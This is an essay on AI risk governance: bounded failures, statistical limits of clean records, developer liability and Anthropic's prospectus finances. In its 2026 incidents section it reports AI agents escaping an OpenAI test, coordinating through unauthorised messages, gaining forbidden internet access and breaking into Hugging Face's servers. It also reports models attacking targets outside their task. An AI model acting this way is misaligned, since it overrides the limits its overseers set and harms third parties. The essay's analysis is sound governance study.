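The two sides agree about the weights but disagree about whether defences improve faster than misuse does, and about how close the copies already are to making Case C possible. Some evidence on the second question comes from August 2025, when OpenAI tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. On questions about the practical know-how behind biological work, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other developers' open models did about as well. These results support the critics, because they mean that withholding a model's weights added little safety unless the closed models were much safer to use. They also support the other side, since one developer's restraint achieves little when similar weights are already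 public. The test measured knowledge, so it does not show that a person with the model could make a weapon.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding such cases individually, with more openness for models shown to be safe in the setting where people will use them. A developer can also give access to a limited group first and watch what happens. Both approaches do the sorting before publication, when the developer can still change its mind.

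## Judging whether most AI failures stay bounded

No AI failure on record has killed people on the scale of Case C or left a government unable to enforce its laws. After each failure, people and institutions remained to pay for the damage and fix the cause. If AI failures stay this limited, much of AI oversight can copy bank regulation. Companies would keep enough money to cover their mistakes, and supervisors would tighten the rules after each one.

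### Why failures might stay small

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one of the most widely discussed cases for expecting most AI failures to stay bounded. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control. They expect AI's harms to come mainly from how people use it, and they think people are slow to use it where mistakes could have serious consequences.

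Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's futures to make decisions about them, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing but didn't help in practice.

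Slow adoption limits harm because people can find faults while few depend on the system. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades gradually expanding their tests. Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same process to stop an AI system that takes instructions too literally, since it would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

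They also argue that people can control an AI system without making its aims perfectly match their own. An organisation can restrict the system's access, monitor it, and install automatic stops. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading may have contributed, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. It is the closest thing in their argument to a bank's buffer, but it consists of defences instead of money, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages however they were written, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer these defences to limits on who may have powerful AI, because such limits fail all at once if a model's weights leak.

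Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and leave out military AI. They accept that a company might be so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and see this as a reason to prevent such concentration. The median is an odd basis for planning a buffer, since the Basel Committee sets bank capital for the worst year in a thousand. A regulator could agree with them about the most likely future and still worry about the others.

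Insurance lawyers have reached a similar view from their own work. In Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, they write that most AI events "could be severe without being catastrophic", such as an AI agent making unauthorised transactions, a cyberattack spreading through a shared supplier, or a robot injuring workers. They add that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI harms a whole civilisation. They are advising companies on cover, and they give no figures for how often either kind of event happens.

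### Attackers do not wait for slow adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the argument about jobs but not the argument about safety. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal at all, and concluded that its dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

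Their reply points out that a hospital has to retrain staff and change its procedures before AI can transform its work, whereas an attacker can use a new model immediately. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse. Protection depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and whether the defenders use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor find grounds for hope in the history of computer security. For years, free software has found flaws in programs on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. But the transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are poorly defended. They think restricting access to the best models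 gains a few months at most before open models catch up.

They also admit that the United States government has done little to build the resilience their argument needs. In 2025 a reader could take the bounded view as a forecast that failures would stay manageable. By May 2026 its authors were saying that this depends on investment that has only begun.

The forecast could also fail in a way that no buffer would soften. A bank's capital can cover a forecast that is somewhat too optimistic, but not a mistake about what kind of danger the bank faces. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". Narayanan repeated the main condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published in the newsletter, where he defended the framework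 unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves.

### The incidents of 2026

The first serious test came in July 2026. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main intrusion to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

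| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11 July | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
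| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it starts stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its agents were involved |

Hugging Face itself noticed the attack, with the help of its AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers use. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.

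OpenAI also reported that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but this did not affect customer data or products. OpenAI then locked away the main model's weights, delayed training runs and tightened its controls.

OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. According to OpenAI, the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages seen in May were.

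OpenAI also let two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

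The damage was modest partly because the agents were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder with the same access who wanted to destroy data might have done far more harm, so the modest damage is little evidence of how strong the defences were.

People who studied the incident drew opposite lessons from it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented it, and that talk of rogue machines lets the company escape blame. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Khlaaf's explanation fits the view that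 AI is a normal technology, but it is only slightly reassuring, because a leading developer had neglected basic practices for weeks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. The public learned of the earliest tests three to four months after they took place. The Anadolu Agency reported that harmful code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. By the end of August, Anthropic had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

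Smaller failures have been more common. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review mention an AI system that cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up a waiting list. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web reported in September that the institute ran OpenAI's models in a fully simulated environment with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

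### What a record without catastrophe can prove

An incident can be recorded only if someone survives it, so, as Bostrom's argument about extinction implies, the absence of a Case D from the record proves very little. Survivors would have recorded a Case C, however, so its absence is real evidence, and statistics can be used to estimate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that each use of an AI system is a trial with the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance equal to 5 per cent:

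(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a record this clean would be less than 5 per cent. The same rule gives the 3,000 years of clean records that a supervisor would need to check a one-in-a-thousand standard for banks.

After 100 trials without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 per cent per trial. After 10,000 it is 0.03 per cent, or about one in 3,300. If the true rate were that high, using the system a million times would produce about 300 catastrophes. Lowering the bound to one in a million beforehand would take three million trials without a catastrophe.

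The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk for this reason. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They also reject estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events to base them on. The 3 ÷ n rule avoids personal estimates, but it has a similar problem, because it works only if past trials resemble future ones.

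Rising capability breaks that condition. Suppose that 10,000 clean trials consist of 2,000 with each of five successive generations of models. If the rate doubles with each generation, a fourth-generation trial counts half as much as a fifth-generation trial, a third-generation trial counts a quarter as much, and so on. The 10,000 trials are then equivalent to 3,875 trials of the latest model, and the upper bound for that model is 3 ÷ 3,875. The bound for the next generation, before any trials of it, is twice as high.

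| How the rate changes with each generation | Upper bound for the fifth generation | Upper bound for the sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| Doubles | 0.077% | 0.155% |
| Rises tenfold | 0.135% | 1.35% |

In the last row, the bound for the next model is 45 times what the simple rule would give. If the first four generations could not have caused a catastrophe, their 8,000 clean trials would be no evidence about the fifth. The British test results suggest that assuming a constant rate is unsafe. The newer model made unrequested attacks at more than four times the rate of the older one, though this figure covers one type of misbehaviour in a simulation.

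The 1,200 agents in the OpenAI tests shared discoveries and influenced one another, so counting them as 1,200 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

Even if most AI failures are bounded, a rare unbounded one can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary AI failures a year that cost 10 million dollars each, or 10 billion dollars in total. Suppose also that the pandemic in Case C has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. At the valuation of 14 trillion dollars, it adds 14 billion dollars a year in expected harm, which is more than half of the total in this invented example.

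### When many copies fail together

AI services may fail together because they share a model, much as banks tend to fail together because they share an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this point to argue against leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies.

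A fund large enough to cover independent AI failures can fall short when businesses share a model. Suppose 1,000 businesses each use an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses suffer one each year, and more than 25 would do so less than once in 10,000 years. A fund that could pay for 25 failures would almost always be enough. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but 99 years in 100 would have none and the other would have 1,000. The fund would cover only 25 of those 1,000 failures, though it would have looked generous during the years without any.

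Defenders of the bounded view reasonably reply that people can also repair a shared failure all at once. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct it for every customer in one update, whereas 1,000 different systems would each need a separate repair. Computer worms became easier to contain partly because of better ways to distribute software updates.

The reply depends on someone spotting the fault in time and understanding it. In July, for example, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing. The team did not realise that the agents were using it to coordinate, and the agents were back the same day. A shared repair also cannot reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.

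Shared safeguards can hamper the response to an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for making capable models widely available to defenders. A company whose defences depend on a single provider's model could also lose them during an attack.

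### How much oversight the bounded case supports

The evidence supports buffer-style oversight for most AI products, and probably for most of a regulator's daily work. A faulty payment service or a biased hiring tool can do serious damage, but society can recover from it, as it could from Case A. It makes sense for regulators to require that companies can pay for such damage, and to improve the rules after failures. Even for these products, Narayanan and Kapoor would also want reporting duties, whistleblower protection and early warning systems.

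The case is much weaker for the few models capable enough to contribute to Case C or D. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was still in development, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that connecting an agent to a network is already a form of deployment, and that Hugging Face's defences contained the intrusion. Still, a regulator who looked only at products on sale would have had no reason to look at this model. A clean history doesn't justify relying on buffers alone for such models, because the record is too short and the models change too quickly.

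The case that most failures stay bounded would weaken further if unrequested attacks rose steadily across several generations of models in tests like the British ones, if a failure hit thousands of customers before the developer could correct it, or if agents broke into a system with destructive aims. Detection times may be the most useful figures to watch. In the OpenAI case, 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message and the alert that led the company to the agents. If that interval does not shrink as models become faster and more capable, failures will be able to spread further before anyone starts to repair them.

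## Checking whether AI developers could pay for the harm

Making a company pay for the damage it causes gives it a reason to be careful and gives its victims some hope of compensation. Both depend on the company having the money. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court could award. The threat of a larger award gives such a company no further reason to be careful, because a smaller one would already take everything it has.

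John Summers examined how this weakens the law in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). The economist Steven Shavell gave the problem its standard form in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

### A precaution that the company will not buy

In Shavell's model, a company decides how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident would cause harm h, and the company has assets y. Suppose the company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, a rule known as strict liability. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

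x + p(x) × h

The company can't lose more than it has, so it minimises this instead:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here min(y, h) is the smaller of the company's assets and the harm. If the company's assets exceed the harm, the two sums are the same, and self-interest leads the company to take the right amount of care. If the harm exceeds its assets, the company ignores the excess when deciding how much care to take.

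In Case B, an electricity failure costs 200 billion dollars. Suppose the chance of it is 0.4 per cent a year, and that the developer could cut this to 0.2 per cent by spending 300 million dollars a year on testing and monitoring. The developer has 20 billion dollars to lose.

| Millions of dollars a year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 300 |
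| Expected harm | 800 | 400 |
| **Total for society** | **800** | **700** |
| Developer's expected payment | 80 | 40 |
| **Total for the developer** | **80** | **340** |

The precaution costs 300 million dollars and spares society 400 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying. The developer doesn't buy it because it would save the developer only 40 million. Cutting the annual chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points is worth one dollar a year for every 500 dollars a company has at stake, so a company would need 150 billion dollars at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

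The developer would have even less reason to limit the damage once a failure had begun. If disconnecting the system faster cut the harm from 200 billion dollars to 100 billion, the developer would still lose its 20 billion.

Shavell also pointed out that companies unable to pay for the harm they cause take on too many dangerous activities and have little reason to buy insurance. If running the electricity system earned the developer 500 million dollars a year, it would go ahead, because it expects to pay only 80 million for accidents, although the expected harm is 800 million. Full insurance at a fair premium would cost it 800 million dollars a year and save it only the 80 million it expects to pay.

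Courts often use a negligence rule instead, under which a company pays only if it was careless. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes the developer's whole expected payment instead of half of it. The developer would then buy the precaution if it had at least 75 billion dollars at stake, half as much as under strict liability. Shavell showed more generally that a negligence rule can lead companies to take proper care even when they could not pay for all the harm. But courts must know which precautions were reasonable, which is difficult when the technology is new. A developer with 20 billion dollars would also still refuse to buy the precaution.

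Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a criticism of the model from a 1990 paper by Randolph Beard. Beard noticed that a company close to bankruptcy in effect gets a discount on precautions, because it would have lost the money anyway if the disaster happened. In the example, the discount is about 600,000 dollars a year on a precaution that costs 300 million. Shavell himself noted that this effect matters little for rare disasters. Trout also reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies behave as the model predicts.

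### The 20 billion dollar test

Trout used the idea to examine the AI industry. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit if governments made developers buy insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and his employer did not fund it.

Trout asked whether each developer could pay a sudden bill of 20 billion dollars. He chose that figure because it seemed to be about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. The largest property and casualty policies, which cover damage and liability, are held by airlines and nuclear operators and are for a few billion dollars each. Some companies have several, but Trout found no reason to think that any company's total exceeds 20 billion.

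By his mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thought it extremely unlikely that any of them would be unable to pay.

The start-ups were in a much weaker position. Most of what they owned was algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which a bankrupt company can't easily sell. Staff can also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce clauses that forbid it. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Trout concluded that a $20 billion damages bill could plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups, leaving victims with only part of what a court had awarded them.

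He was less sure about the biggest ones. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors, but those investors might instead panic and try to pull out. He thought xAI was safer because it had an expensive supercomputer and its owner, Elon Musk, was the richest man in the world. Musk's wealth is weaker security than it seems, because shareholders are not normally responsible for a company's debts. Musk could choose to rescue xAI, but a court could not ordinarily make him. A large technology company could also use this rule to protect itself by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money, though courts sometimes hold the parent company liable anyway.

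Trout's test shows what compulsory insurance could change, since insurers could not cover much more than 20 billion dollars for one company. But it is a weak test of whether developers could pay for the disasters that worry people most, such as Case B, which would cost ten times as much.

Insurers as a group could not easily make up the difference. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, their equivalent of a bank's capital, at about 1.1 trillion dollars. Case B would use up 18 per cent of it. He estimates that the same insurers have promised 30 to 45 trillion dollars of cover, some 30 to 40 times their surplus. They can do this because they do not expect all their customers to claim at once, but many might if an AI model they shared failed.

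Little of this money is currently available for AI disasters. Trout says developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, acts of war, and failures of critical infrastructure. The last of these exclusions would mean that Case B is not covered.

### Anthropic's accounts

Trout had to piece together the start-ups' finances from press reports. More reliable figures for one of them, Anthropic, became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. OpenAI has put off its listing until at least 2027, so investors and regulators have no comparable document for it.

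Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the main figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The third-quarter figures come from an amended filing a week later, covered in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | about $42 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $80.7 billion |
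| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's net losses are mostly an accounting effect, so they are less alarming than they look for anyone hoping to collect damages. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that they could swap for shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules made it record the increase as a loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that this explains 72.4 billion of the 80.7 billion dollars lost in the first half of the year. The operating loss, which is based on revenue minus the cost of running the business, is a better guide, and it has almost disappeared.

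The company also has far more cash than it had when Trout was writing. It ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on his blog thezvi, read the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand. The share sale in November raised roughly another $79.4 billion for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

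If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic now has about 210 billion dollars. That would pay Trout's 20 billion dollar bill ten times over and, on paper, cover all of Case B. It is also more than the 150 billion dollars at which a developer would buy the precaution in Shavell's model. Trout had written that the start-ups would probably turn out either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and within a year Anthropic had moved a long way from the first towards the second.

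However, the 210 billion dollars is not set aside for victims. Anthropic has agreed to spend about 895 billion dollars, nearly all of it on computing, through purchase commitments and leases. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes two of the contracts. One commits the company to spending at least 110 billion dollars with Amazon over ten years. The other, with Musk's AI business SpaceXAI, is worth up to 120.5 billion dollars and will cost about 3.1 billion dollars a month once all the computers are running.

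The final cost may be lower. Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times count that put the agreements at up to 807 billion dollars, with some depending on conditions such as how much computing capacity the suppliers deliver.

The commitments would matter most after a disaster. Victims might wait years for a judgment, and in the meantime the SpaceXAI contract alone could cost Anthropic 37 billion dollars a year. If Anthropic went bankrupt, American law would generally rank the victims equally with other unsecured creditors, including suppliers whose contracts Anthropic had broken. Suppose Anthropic owed the victims 200 billion dollars and the suppliers 300 billion, after the suppliers had resold what computing they could. Then 210 billion dollars in cash would cover 42 per cent of each group's claim, and the victims would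 get 84 billion.

Insurance may not fill such a gap. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic told investors that its existing cover may be insufficient for claims arising from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour. The company said it might not find cover for some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all. It added that the cover needed after a catastrophe might be beyond any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

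Companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to mention every risk they can think of, so a warning is poor evidence that the event is likely. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. But the claim about insurers' capacity does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is, and it is consistent with Trout's estimates.

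### Why market value is poor security

Anthropic was worth about 1.5 trillion dollars at the price investors paid in the November sale, and it reached around 2 trillion on its first day of trading. Both figures are several times the 200 billion dollars of Case B, but they don't show that the company could pay that amount.

Market value is what investors think a company's future profits are worth today. A company can turn some of it into cash by selling new shares. Before a disaster, a developer worth 1.5 trillion dollars could raise 200 billion by selling new investors about 12 per cent of the enlarged company. After a disaster, those investors would be buying shares in a company with 200 billion dollars of damages to pay, a worse reputation and perhaps an order to stop operating. If its future business were worth only 150 billion, it could not raise the money even by selling everything.

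Bankers call it wrong-way risk when collateral loses its value in the event it was meant to cover. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank may reduce its capital requirement if a borrower pledges good collateral, but the borrower's own shares do not count because they would be nearly worthless by the time the borrower failed to pay.

A fall of almost 90 per cent may be more plausible for an AI developer than for BP, which had more to sell. BP lost more than half its market value in about ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, but still paid over 60 billion dollars in the following years, partly by selling oilfields that were as useful to other companies as they had been before the spill. An AI developer's staff could leave, and its customers could stop buying within days, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use. Five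 of them provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

If the developer went bankrupt, its most valuable remaining asset might be the model that caused the disaster. The administrator would have a reason to sell the model's weights to pay creditors, and the buyer might be less careful than the developer was. A regulator could forbid the sale, but that would leave less money for the victims.

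Anthropic's value has already fallen by more than the cost of Case B without any disaster. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that in October some investors cut their valuation of the company from about 2 trillion dollars to 1.5 trillion in a week, after it disclosed financial details at a private event. Disputes with governments also affect its value. The Pentagon has labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warned this could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

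The companies best placed to rescue Anthropic would be harmed too. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Nvidia, which makes many of the chips Anthropic depends on, was due to buy 10 billion dollars of Anthropic's shares in the November offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. A disaster severe enough to bankrupt one leading developer would probably reduce demand for AI everywhere, which would lower the value of all three investors.

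The table compares what the various payers have with a 20 billion dollar bill and with the costs of Cases B and C.

| | $20 billion | Case B: $200 billion | Case C: about $14 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | Yes | Possibly, by selling assets and borrowing | No |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Yes, from cash | On paper, but suppliers would compete for the money | No |
| Smaller start-ups | Mostly no | No | No |
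| American property and casualty insurers together | Yes, at the limit for one company | Only with 18 per cent of their surplus, and current policies exclude it | No |

### Whether lack of money is the main problem

Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose forthcoming article on insuring AI risk has a title beginning *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*, sees developers' inability to pay as a central reason to expect them to take too little care. He proposes compulsory insurance that would start paying only after a disaster had used up all of a developer's own assets, so that the developer would still have everything to lose. Trout had taken a similar view of the problem in earlier work, but he changed his mind when he checked the companies' finances, and wrote that the conclusion surprised him. He now thinks that competition and overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than lack of money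 does. He still favours compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer could require the same precautions of all developers.

Trout supports this with a thought experiment. His instinct is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep 20 billion dollars, or even 80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, so something other than money must be driving them.

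The experiment is weaker than it looks, because in Shavell's model a developer facing a disaster as large as Case B would skip the precaution with either 20 billion or 80 billion dollars at stake. The precaution is worth 40 million a year to the developer with 20 billion at stake and 160 million with 80 billion, both well below the 300 million it costs. Someone who shares Weil's view could say that Altman and Musk would not change their behaviour because 80 billion dollars is still too little.

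Trout has a better argument. The simple model counts only the money a company has now and ignores future profits, which the owners also lose if the company collapses. Including those profits changes the result for a developer worth 1.5 trillion dollars. If Case B would destroy the company, cutting the chance of Case B by 0.2 percentage points is worth 3 billion dollars a year to the shareholders, ten times the cost of the precaution. A company's market value can therefore give its owners a strong reason to take care, even though it is poor security for victims.

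On this reasoning, valuable developers ought to be very cautious. Trout's explanation is that they may not be because they are racing each other. In a race, the cost of a precaution includes the delay it causes. If testing delayed the developer's new models enough to cost it 1 per cent of its value each year, it would lose 15 billion dollars, five times the benefit of the test. The developer would skip the test even though it could pay for Case B and had strong reason to avoid that harm, and holding more cash would not change its decision.

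Trout offers several kinds of evidence that the race has this effect. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected the winners to take an enormous market. Start-ups that were losing money had to keep growing or lose their backers, so falling behind was a more immediate danger than a rare disaster. Developers worked hard on errors such as invented facts, because customers notice them, but news reports described companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also closed the team it had set up to work on controlling future superhuman systems.

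Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions among its examples, fewer chose the strongest answer, "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The survey recorded opinions about the field, so it is only indirect evidence of what companies spend.

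Overconfidence would add to the problem. A company that believes a disaster is ten times less likely than it really is will value precautions against it at a tenth of their worth, however large the company's assets. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups, partly because founders tend to be optimists and partly because disasters are too rare for them to learn from.

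Events in 2026 give some support to both sides of this argument. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used its models to build better ones, and that it would not slow down on its own. Trout would expect this. But the company also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, and after the share sale its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe.

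Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This may help a little, because a director could cite the duty when arguing for an expensive precaution. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so the victims of a disaster could not rely on it.

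Comparing rich developers with poor ones is one way to separate the two explanations. If lack of money were the main problem, Google and Meta, which could easily pay a 20 billion dollar bill, should take much more care than the start-ups. But Trout collected complaints that Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, put products before safety, which favours his explanation for harms of that size. The comparison doesn't help with Case C, because none of the developers could pay. Even one with 1.5 trillion dollars at stake could lose only about a ninth of the 14 trillion, so it would still have reason to reject many precautions whose benefits to everyone else exceeded their cost.

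## Bonds and compulsory insurance in other hazardous industries

Mines, oil wells and nuclear reactors can also cause more harm than their owners could pay for. Governments often require financial assurance, which is proof in advance that money will be available to pay for harm or clean-up. A company that cannot provide it is not allowed to start work.

### How an authority arranges the money

The authority starts by estimating the loss. For a mine or a well, this is roughly what a contractor would charge to restore the site if the owner disappeared. The authority then sets the amount, chooses which instruments it will accept, defines the event that releases the money, and updates the arrangement as costs and risks change.

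A company with ten oil wells on American federal land would need 710,000 dollars to clean them up, based on the average of 71,000 dollars per well cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog. The company could buy a surety bond, a promise by a third party (the surety) to pay up to a fixed sum if the company does not meet its obligation. At a price of 2 per cent a year, a bond for the full amount would cost 14,200 dollars annually. If the company plugs its wells and restores the land, the authority releases the bond. If it goes bankrupt first, the surety pays up to 710,000 dollars. If it drills two more wells, the authority should raise the bond by 142,000 dollars.

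| Instrument | Who pays | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fund, cash or government securities | The company, in advance | The money exists and survives a bankruptcy | It ties up capital, and a fund that grows slowly is too small if the business closes early |
| Letter of credit | A bank, when the authority demands it | Payment is quick, with no argument about fault | It uses up the company's credit and needs renewing |
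| Surety bond | A surety company, up to a fixed sum | It is cheap for a sound company, and the surety checks who is sound | Weak companies may not get one, and the sum may be too low |
| Insurance | Insurers, from many companies' premiums | It can cover an accident far larger than one company's premiums | Policies have exclusions, and the company may take less care |
| The company's own guarantee | The company, after the event | It costs almost nothing | It fails when the company does |

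A surety bond works more like a loan than like insurance. An insurer expects to pay some claims without being repaid, but a surety expects the company to repay whatever it pays out, so it studies the company's finances and may demand collateral.

### A minimum from 1960

The Bureau of Land Management requires a bond from each company that leases federal land for oil and gas. It set the minimum for one lease at $10,000 in 1960 and did not change it for 64 years. Adjusted for inflation, that minimum would have been about $106,000 by 2024. A company could also cover all its wells in one state for $25,000, or all its wells in the country for $150,000, amounts set in 1951.

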